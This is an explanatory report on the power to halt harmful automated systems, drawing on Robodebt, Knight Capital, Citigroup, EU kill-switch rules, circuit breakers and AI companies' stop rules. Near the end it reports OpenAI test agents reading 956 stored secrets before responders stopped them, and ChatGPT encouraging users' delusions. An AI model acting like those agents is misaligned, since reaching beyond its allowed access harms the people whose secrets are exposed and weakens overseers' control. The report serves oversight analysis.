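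On January 6, while Campbell was away, DHS's acting head asked for legal advice on averaging. The program had been running for 18 months, and DHS had never obtained advice on whether this use of averaging was lawful. The royal commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request because she was concerned that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might learn that the program was unlawful.

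The Ombudsman was already examining the program and asked DSS about its legal basis. DSS at first withheld the 2014 advice. It later handed the advice over, along with a new opinion that contradicted it and a false claim that DHS had changed its plan to address the earlier concerns. The head of DSS, who had not seen the 2014 advice, then signed a letter stating that the program complied with the law. The Ombudsman relied heavily on this letter in an April 2017 report, and both departments later cited the report to defend the program.

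### Warnings that did not stop the program

Officials received at least five more legal warnings after the partial halt began.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging alone is not enough evidence of a debt | DHS does not appeal, and continues to use averaging |
| July 2017 | A barrister, Peter Hanks, challenges the program's legality at a conference | DHS's chief counsel sends Campbell a summary; DHS seeks no outside advice |
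| August 2018 | An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sends DSS draft advice on averaging | DSS pays for the draft but never has it completed |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advise that a recipient's lawsuit has good prospects | DHS takes five months to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government legal adviser, finds that averaging does not comply with the law | The minister orders a halt 45 days later |

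The tribunal could cancel the debt of the person who appealed, but its ruling did not stop DHS from using the same method on everyone else. Several decisions in 2016 and 2017 went against DHS. Appealing those decisions might have led to a ruling that DHS could not ignore, so accepting an occasional loss was safer for anyone who wanted the program to continue. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the government publish first-instance decisions with significant legal conclusions and bring them to the attention of senior officials.

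The Clayton Utz draft shows how an organization can fail to act on advice without anyone rejecting it. DSS lawyers left the policy officers who had requested the advice to decide what to do with it. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, kept asking about the draft, and her managers agreed to prepare a briefing for the minister, but by December 2018 nobody was working on the briefing. Campbell had moved from DHS to head DSS in September 2017. The royal commission thought the manager responsible for the draft must have realized it would be highly problematic for Campbell.

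The royal commission recommended that departments complete draft legal advice within three months or record their reasons for not doing so. Under that rule, DSS would have had to decide whether to complete the Clayton Utz draft by mid-November 2018, a year before the halt. An official could still have recorded a poor reason, but would have had to do so under their own name.

### The halt in November 2019

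Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt within days of the filing. The royal commission found that the government tried in both cases to avoid a ruling on averaging. While the Masterton case was pending, DHS's new head, Renée Leon, persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from a follow-up report. She told the Ombudsman in March that the legal position was "not uncertain". The government solicitors' advice arrived less than three weeks later, and Leon did not correct her statement.

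Leon received the Solicitor-General's opinion on September 24. Stuart Robert, the minister then responsible, did not learn of it until October 29, and DSS received it on November 7. The royal commission suggested that the delay may have partly reflected a culture in both departments that discouraged people from passing on bad news, and it did not accuse Leon of bad faith.

On November 8, Robert ordered DHS to stop using averaged tax data, ten days after hearing about the opinion. The royal commission found that he had known about the solicitors' draft advice since July 4, four months before the order. On November 19, he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The government closed what remained of the program on June 30, 2020.

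### How each department left legality to the other

The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the program, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was in charge of the law. A DHS official could assume that DSS would object again if income averaging was unlawful. A DSS official could read the promise of "no change" in the Cabinet proposal and assume that DHS had dropped the idea.

SBS reports that in 2015 the Department of Human Services (DHS) sought legal advice three times without explicitly asking whether income averaging was lawful. The royal commission accepted that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the Department of Social Services (DSS), did not know in 2015 that DHS would go ahead with averaging. But it found that she had avoided asking too closely how the program would work without averaging, because DHS was resisting DSS's advice and the minister wanted the program. *‘Compromised’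 in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that the commission also found both departments' in-house legal teams "compromised".

Dividing responsibility this way encourages people to leave a problem to somebody else, as Darley and Latané's bystanders did, but it does not explain everything that happened. By 2017, officials in both departments knew about income averaging and had reason to doubt that it was lawful. The royal commission found that some of them worked to keep those doubts from the Ombudsman. A clearer division of duties might have prevented the launch in 2015, but by 2017 officials also needed to face consequences for hiding a warning.

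Some officials had a better excuse because averaging was an old practice, the law allowed it in certain cases, and recipients had a chance to correct the figures. New ministers and department heads could also point to the Ombudsman's report. DHS repeatedly described averaging as a "last resort", but this defense is weak for anyone who saw the department's figures, because it used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20.

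The royal commission's recommendations would make it harder for each department to rely on the other. Any proposal to Cabinet would have to state whether it needs a change in the law and include the relevant legal advice. The two departments would also have to consult each other and disclose advice where their work overlaps. These rules would have put DSS's 2014 advice in front of ministers, but they would not give a named official the right to suspend a program while a legal doubt is resolved. A minister who read the advice and wanted the savings could still go ahead.

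### Repayments and findings about individuals

The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the program, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. By July 2017, Tudge knew of at least two suicides that relatives had linked to the program, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

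The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. The NACC found that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers in 2015, and that Wilson did so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

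The finding against Withnell is relevant to divided responsibility because, if DHS misled DSS about its plans, deception partly explains why DSS did not object again in 2015. Campbell and Morrison were cleared of corrupt conduct, which is a much narrower charge than poor management, so the decision does not mean that they handled the program well.

### How typical Robodebt was

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted organizations to abandon, from chatbots to police software. Organizations had abandoned 24 of them by the time of the study, usually by choice. The researchers built a timeline for each case from news articles, court records and other public documents, and grouped the events into six phases:

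1. Discovery: the public learns that the system exists or causes harm. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before residents heard about it.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home care nurses filled out assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate what a proposed algorithm would do to their care.
3. Dissemination: critics reach a wider audience. Oregon dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about it.
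4. Dialogue: the owner responds. An executive at the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the system.
6. Death: the organization stops using the system and deals, or fails to deal, with the people it harmed.

The phases can repeat or occur in a different order, and some cases skip a few. Robodebt went through several of them more than once. It was criticized and repaired in 2017, and later legal challenges ended it.

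Johnson and colleagues found that organizations abandoned consumer products faster than systems that make decisions about people who may not know an algorithm is involved. Chatbot users can see mistakes and post them online, but a welfare recipient may only get a letter. Stand-alone products were also easier to abandon than systems that other work depended on. Public notice, access for independent auditors and press coverage tended to speed up the decision to abandon a system. The process took much longer, often several years, when a court or government agency had to force the organization to act.

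Robodebt fits this pattern except for press coverage. It made decisions about people who did not choose to use it, the budget depended on it, and legal action ended it. But although newspapers and broadcasters criticized it heavily from December 2016, the government kept it for almost three more years and used the media to attack people who complained. Publicity probably works better against a company that can lose customers than against a department whose recipients cannot go elsewhere.

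### The Arkansas home care algorithm

Arkansas replaced human assessments with an algorithm called RUGs to decide how many hours of home care to give people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The algorithm cut some people's care sharply, and nobody in the state government could explain to one of them why. That person wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessors.

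State officials resisted abandoning the algorithm. The state gave it up after three years of work by affected people, lawyers and journalists, and after a state court had invalidated it. Officials then had to quickly find another way to allocate care. The lack of a fallback had made the algorithm harder to stop and made the eventual halt more disruptive.

The state paid US$460,000 to settle with three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others whose care it had cut received nothing. The algorithm's developer, interRAI, paid none of the settlement. Johnson and colleagues argue that this arrangement gives vendors little reason to change a harmful product, which they can keep selling elsewhere. The arrangement also adds to a deployer's dependence on its vendor, since the deployer pays for faults in a system it did not design. The state still deserves much of the blame, because it chose to use the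 algorithm and then defended it.

In a similar case in Idaho, the lawyers for Medicaid recipients spent more than US$40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to obtain a settlement. Few individuals could pay for that, and the benefit to any one person would rarely justify it. Relying on lawsuits therefore leaves many harmful systems running, even where the law favors the recipients.

### What public cases leave out

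In Johnson and colleagues' sample, 24 of the 40 systems were abandoned, but that 60 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often campaigns succeed. They chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation, which left out campaigns that nobody reported on, and they stopped adding cases when they found no new themes. They searched in English, so they probably missed cases elsewhere, and they counted a product as abandoned if even one of its many customers dropped it. They could not see private reasons for a decision, such as pressure from shareholders. The factors they identified are plausible explanations, but the study did not measure how much difference each one makes.

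*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) combined public records with a survey of people who work on AI systems. Among 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies, it found 91 abandoned systems. Ethical concerns such as bias or privacy played a part in 81 of them, and resource constraints in only four. The survey's 28 respondents described 17 systems that their organizations had abandoned or, in the respondents' view, should have abandoned. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three of those cases, while technical difficulties were a factor in 14 and resource constraints in nine.

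Part of this difference comes from timing, because 85 percent of the database systems were already deployed when their owners abandoned them, while many of the surveyed projects ended before deployment. Outsiders are also unlikely to learn that a company dropped a system because it cost too much. The survey is small and its respondents volunteered, so its proportions are only suggestive. Most respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to abandon a system. In five of the 17 cases, the organization carried on although the respondent thought it should stop.

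Chappidi and Singh also excluded many systems from their count because their owners had only suspended them in one place or had brought them back after a change. A public announcement that an organization has withdrawn a system is therefore weak evidence that the system is gone for good.

Abandoning a system also does not undo its past decisions, and Johnson and colleagues found that most organizations did not revisit them. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) discusses the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims for possible fraud. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but government reports that year showed fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. Frimpong proposes that organizations assign responsibility for reviewing and correcting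 past decisions when they withdraw a system. By refunding Robodebt payments, Australia did more than most organizations to correct past decisions, though the refunds followed a class action.

### A hospital committee that could act quickly

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a software alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the software was raising too many false alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the committee's chair co-wrote (Finlayson et al., 2021).

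The committee's speed suggests that a group can decide quickly when it clearly has the power to stop a system. The committee also had an easier decision than the Australian officials. The hospital's own staff had to deal with the false alerts, so the people who saw the evidence were close to the committee. Doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis without the software, and no budget depended on keeping it.

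The hospital could decide alone to stop using the alert, but Epic, a medical software company, owned the model and had supplied it to several hundred US hospitals. After independent investigations found flaws in the model, Epic overhauled it and recommended training the new version on each hospital's own data, according to Johnson and colleagues.

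## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the kill switches that trading rules now require

On August 1, 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI in today's sense, but the case is relevant because regulators have since written into law detailed rights to halt trading systems, and firms and exchanges have had to use them.

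Knight handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

### The server that missed an update

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 the firm updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had not used since 2003, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

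Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on again, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

The technician who installed the new code missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

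At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Stopping the router then would have caused little disruption, because regular trading had not begun. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The word "disabled" could also sound reassuring to anyone who knew that Power Peg was obsolete.

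### Forty-five minutes of unintended orders

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts at the opening. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

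Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012) report in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* that the New York Stock Exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening and that some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers. Trading volume kept rising until 9:58.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This rolled them back to a version that contained the fault, the mistake O'Brien and colleagues caution against, and those servers began activating Power Peg too. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders even if no one knew the cause.

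It is unclear who stopped the trading. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) says that exchange officials first called at about 9:35 and had to call several times "before deciding to shut the firm off". The report relies on anonymous sources, and the SEC's order does not describe the exchange's role.

On average, the fault cost Knight about $10 million a minute. Suppose that disconnecting the router for the morning would have cost $2 million in lost business. Waiting five minutes for a diagnosis would have cost about $51 million if the router was faulty, so disconnecting it had the lower expected cost if the probability of a fault was above about 4 percent. With the exchange on the phone and an unexplained position growing, the probability was surely much higher. The per-minute figure is rough because the final loss also depended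 on the prices Knight got when it disposed of the shares.

Knight needed emergency financing within days and combined with another trading company, GETCO, the following year.

### What Knight was missing

Knight bore most of the loss itself, so it had a strong financial reason to stop quickly, but it still took 45 minutes. Other investors traded at distorted prices, but some gained and some lost. Knight's delay therefore can't be explained, as xAI's might be, by a company keeping the benefits of a system while other people bore the harm.

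With an automatic limit, no one would have had to decide to stop trading. Knight had no cap on its total exposure that could block new orders. It knew how to build one, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached profit-and-loss limits.

Staff also had no written procedure for a serious incident. The SEC concluded that they needed "clear guidance" about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, the technology team tried to repair the system rather than disconnect it. No public evidence shows that anyone asked to disconnect the router and was refused, so Knight may have lacked a person who knew that disconnecting it was their job.

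Knight had a warning about its controls in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### The US market access rule

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010 and which mostly took effect in July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

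Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. According to the SEC, nobody intended the weaker wording and the chief executive did not notice it.

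Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so it probably added little to Knight's existing incentive to prevent such losses. The larger weakness was that Knight assessed itself, and its assessors checked the existing controls without noticing that others were missing.

### The EU's kill switch

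The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) specifies more precisely what algorithmic trading firms must be able to stop. Its best-known requirement is "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Several of the regulation's requirements address problems Knight had.

| EU requirement | What it might have done at Knight |
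|---|---|
| Cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once | Removed waiting orders, but not reversed completed trades or kept the router from sending more |
| Disable a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it | Stopped the faulty server early, if the number was low enough |
| Generate an alert within five seconds of unexpected trading | Given staff a warning designed for them to read |
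| Have a policy for using the kill functionality and arrangements for shutting systems down, and test them every year | Told the technology team when to disconnect |
| Test contact channels, including outside trading hours | Connected worried employees with someone who had authority to act |

Knight's router kept running until somebody stopped it. The required automatic disabling is especially useful because it stops a system without anyone having to act and keeps it off until a designated person turns it back on.

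Compliance staff must at all times have either access to the kill functionality or contact with someone who has it. This gives people whose job is not to make money from trading a way to stop it. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithms in real time, and the risk team cannot report to the trader.

The rules deliberately make limits hard to override. If an automatic control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk team must verify it and a designated individual must authorize it. The firm may override the control only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

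Under the regulation, each firm writes its own policy on who uses the kill functionality and when. A bank could therefore have an excellent switch but a policy that makes people hesitate to use it. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, calls an effective switch essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

Exchanges hold a second kill switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's orders in certain circumstances, including when the member cannot do so for technical reasons or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. An exchange can therefore cancel one faulty firm's orders without closing the market to everyone else.

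### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

In May 2022, Citigroup's London trading business was slow to stop a mistaken trade despite having many automatic controls. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

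The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down, so the system substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. It then showed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. Some warnings were for hard blocks, which no trader could override and which stopped $248 billion of the orders. The rest were for soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of them without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final screen that showed the remaining value as about $196 billion.

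Another $7 billion failed to get through, and the remaining orders went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day. As it sold, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader noticed a strange position, traced it to the error and cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4 percent. Citigroup lost $48 million.

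The people responsible for watching the trading did not stop it. It was a UK public holiday, and the team that normally monitored internal orders had handed over to another desk six minutes before the error. The covering desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the desk's staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The risk team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

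The covering desk had missed an important alert before, in May 2018, when it noticed too late that an exchange had rejected one half of a paired trade. Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that both it and Citigroup's own risk and compliance functions had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls from 2018 onward.

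The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013. Another control, which suspended trading in a share after its price moved too far, was too loose. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. Citigroup reset the threshold and added the basket limit within two weeks of the error.

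The two UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total, partly for breaching rules that require trading systems to prevent erroneous orders. Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94 percent of the mistaken basket by value, while the monitoring teams stopped none of it. The case supports automatic limits but gives little reassurance about monitoring that relies on people to read alerts. It can't show how often the newer rules succeed, because errors that a firm catches early rarely lead to a published notice.

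In 2024, after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms apply limits to orders before sending them, according to Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*. ESMA (2026) issued new guidance in February because national supervisors still differed in how they checked these controls and firms' governance and testing.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading across a market when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified. US exchanges adopted the first ones in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 22.6 percent in a day.

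Under the current rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a 13 percent fall pauses it again. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day, but a 20 percent fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

Exchanges have had trouble choosing the triggers. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts that the early triggers were fixed numbers of points, which became smaller percentages as the index rose. In October 1997, a fall of only 4.5 percent stopped trading, and the exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10 percent. In May 2010, the market fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes without a halt, and the exchanges later lowered the trigger to 7 percent. Citigroup's forgotten 15 percent threshold is a smaller example of a limit that nobody revised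 when conditions changed.

The current system was first seriously tested in March 2020, when fears about Covid-19 set off four halts in eight trading days. On March 16, the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent one second after the market opened. Exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities each time, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades contracts linked to the index, was slower. It stopped trading manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call, which took about a minute, and investors traded roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays.

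Price swings became smaller once trading resumed, and the Working Group concluded from this that the halts had calmed the market. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because swings often shrink after a sudden shock anyway, and nobody can observe what those four days would have looked like without halts. The exchanges were also evaluating their own rules. The index still closed below the 7 percent line on three of the four days, but a circuit breaker is supposed to give people time to think, not to prevent a justified fall.

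### Do people rush to trade before a halt?

An announced trigger can change how investors trade before prices reach it. Investors who fear being unable to sell may sell early, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a circuit breaker to one without. In the market with the breaker, prices become much more volatile and trading surges as the trigger approaches, making a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. In the model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

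China's experience in January 2016 fits the model. Its exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that month, and it halted trading on January 4 and 7. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found, in a small group of stocks, that a related rush toward the daily ceilings on individual share prices grew six-fold when the market came within 3 percent of a trigger.

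The evidence from the United States is mixed. The WFE, an international trade body for exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. The Working Group also rejected the magnet effect at 7 and 13 percent, partly because the index kept falling after it passed 7 percent. This argument is unconvincing because the magnet effect concerns how quickly prices approach a trigger, not whether they settle there. A better argument is that the index turned back on March 11 after falling 6.07 percent.

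The length of the halt may explain some of the difference. Someone who wants to sell can easily wait out a 15-minute pause but has good reason to hurry if the market is about to close for the rest of the day. A US advisory committee quoted by the Working Group noted that selling in China intensified near the 7 percent limit as people tried to trade before the market closed. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger, which would close US markets for the day, because it had no data.

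Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) quotes a source at a European stock market who thought that halts in individual shares worked well but market-wide halts could increase uncertainty. A narrower halt also leaves investors free to trade everything else, so they have less to lose by waiting.

### What carries over to AI systems

Automatic limits should work for AI agents whose actions a company can count, such as payments, deleted files or password requests. OpenAI's test agents read 956 stored secrets on July 19, 2026, while responders were still investigating an alert. A cap on the number of secrets each test run could read might have stopped the agents before anyone understood the cause. Tracing each action to an agent and its owner, as EU trading firms must do for orders, would also have made it easier to decide which tests to halt.

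The duty to test contact channels outside working hours would be equally useful. Citigroup's error happened on a public holiday, and three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends. By making a few calls on a Sunday morning, a company can check whether the people authorized to stop a system answer their phones.

Trading losses are unusually easy to measure. Knight's staff could watch a position grow in dollars, and a computer can compare dollars with a limit several times a second. No similar measure existed for the delusions that some ChatGPT users developed over weeks of private conversation, or for the false debts that Robodebt created. An alert within five seconds is little help when the harm takes months to appear, but a slower trigger could still work. For example, the Australian government could have decided in advance to suspend income averaging after a certain number of tribunal rulings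 against it, though officials would have had little evidence for choosing the number.

A trading firm also has a strong reason to set sensible limits, because it pays for most of its own errors. An AI company whose errors mostly harm other people has less reason to choose a strict limit, or to tighten one it loosened during a busy period. Someone outside the product team should therefore approve changes to the limits.

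Restarting is different too. A circuit breaker's halt can end automatically after 15 minutes because it responds to panic, which may pass, and there is usually nothing to repair. Knight's router would have resumed sending bad orders after a pause of any length. Most of the AI failures in the earlier cases resemble the router's, so a timer can reasonably end a halt only if the halt was a precaution and nobody has found a fault.

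Every order on a stock exchange passes through an organization that can refuse it. Cloud providers and app stores can sometimes block an AI product, but they may not see what it is doing wrong, and nobody can block all use of a model whose weights are public.

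## Stop rights in AI companies' rules and in AI law

AI companies work under looser rules than trading firms, and most of those rules cover releasing a new model rather than stopping one already in use.

This difference matters most when decision-makers disagree or do nothing. Deadlock keeps a new model off the market, since release normally requires someone's approval, but it leaves a deployed model running.

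Three companies have policies on dangerous capabilities: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its models. The main laws are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Who may stop a system | Trigger | If nobody decides | Who may override | Known use |
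|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Chief executive or a delegate | Dangerous capability without sufficient safeguards | New model waits; released model keeps running | The board | Model reached the top level in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | The committee | A safety or security concern | Management's decision stands | Unclear | Two formal delays of releases |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Their judgment of catastrophic risk | New model waits; released model keeps running | The board | No withdrawal of a released model publicly known |
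| Google DeepMind's framework | A corporate governance body | Dangerous capability without an adequate safety case | New model waits; released model keeps running | Unclear | None publicly known |
| Microsoft's draft code | Left open | Left open | Model keeps running | Left open | Still a draft |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer, provider or national regulator | Reason to think the system poses a risk or breaks the law | System keeps running | Courts | Main duties start in December 2027 |
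| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | A breach or a serious systemic risk | Model stays on the market | Courts | None publicly known |
| California's SB 53 | No official | None; companies must follow their own frameworks | Model keeps running | Not applicable | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No official | None; similar to California's | Model keeps running | Not applicable | Starts in January 2027 |

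### OpenAI's chief executive decides

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

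The group cannot block a release by withholding its advice, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. The framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". Those leaders also appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The group may still have real authority when the chief executive has no time to study the evidence and follows its recommendation. But a chief executive determined to launch can overrule it, and then only the board can reverse the decision.

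Under the framework, OpenAI commits to much less once a model is in use. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it does not promise to suspend the model in the meantime. Urgent risks go through a fast track, which has no deadline. The group handles the report quickly, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leaders.

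In the 2025 version, OpenAI also lowered the priority of safety drills in favor of continuous attempts to break its models' safeguards. These attempts find faults in a model but don't show whether staff can respond to one, as a drill does. Responding was the harder problem in July 2026, when responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the test agents.

Most of the failures in the earlier cases would fall outside the framework. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a chatbot that encourages one person's delusions is far below that level. OpenAI handles such faults under other policies, which matter more in the typical decision to halt a system.

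The framework's strongest provision requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, making it the first model to receive that rating, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had paused some of its work in August, before it was sure of the rating.

Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objects that the company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical but did not. The group considers the safeguards for Astra improvised. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that a rewrite was still under way in mid-August. Early caution was better than waiting for a finished document, but the episode shows a weakness in the rule. The company that has to halt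 also writes the standard for ending the halt, and it can do so while under pressure to launch.

### The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, two of which affect decisions to halt a model. On safety and security decisions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent's board can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release.

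The rule about profits could greatly lower the stop threshold. In the earlier example, a false stop cost 10, and a company that bore a fifth of the loss of 100 halted only when the chance of that loss was above 33 percent. Suppose half of the 10 is lost profit and half is disruption to customers. A director who follows the rule ignores the lost profit, weighs the 5 of disruption against the full loss of 100, and should halt at 4.8 percent.

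The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than most companies offer, though the public does not know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

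Both requests concerned releases. It is less clear whether the committee could withdraw a model that people already use. OpenAI (2025) described the committee's authority as the power to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Not For Private Gain refers in one place to halting releases and in another to stopping deployment. OpenAI has not published the board document that defines the committee's authority, or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

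A committee can act only on problems it knows about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help them oversee the company. It is also unknown whether anyone told them about the warnings of May and June 2026. If nobody did, the committee had formal authority over the test agents but no practical way to use it.

The committee's independence is also limited. In September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so largely the same people oversaw and ran the business. The agreements with the attorneys general required the nonprofit to have a second director from outside the corporation's board within a year. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has since appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at the US government's AI testing center.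 Christiano joins the committee and will attend the corporation's board meetings without a vote.

### Stopping research within 35 seconds

OpenAI's fastest method for stopping a model applies to its own research. In November 2026 it announced a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training and tests. In *Control Room*, OpenAI promises that the system will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

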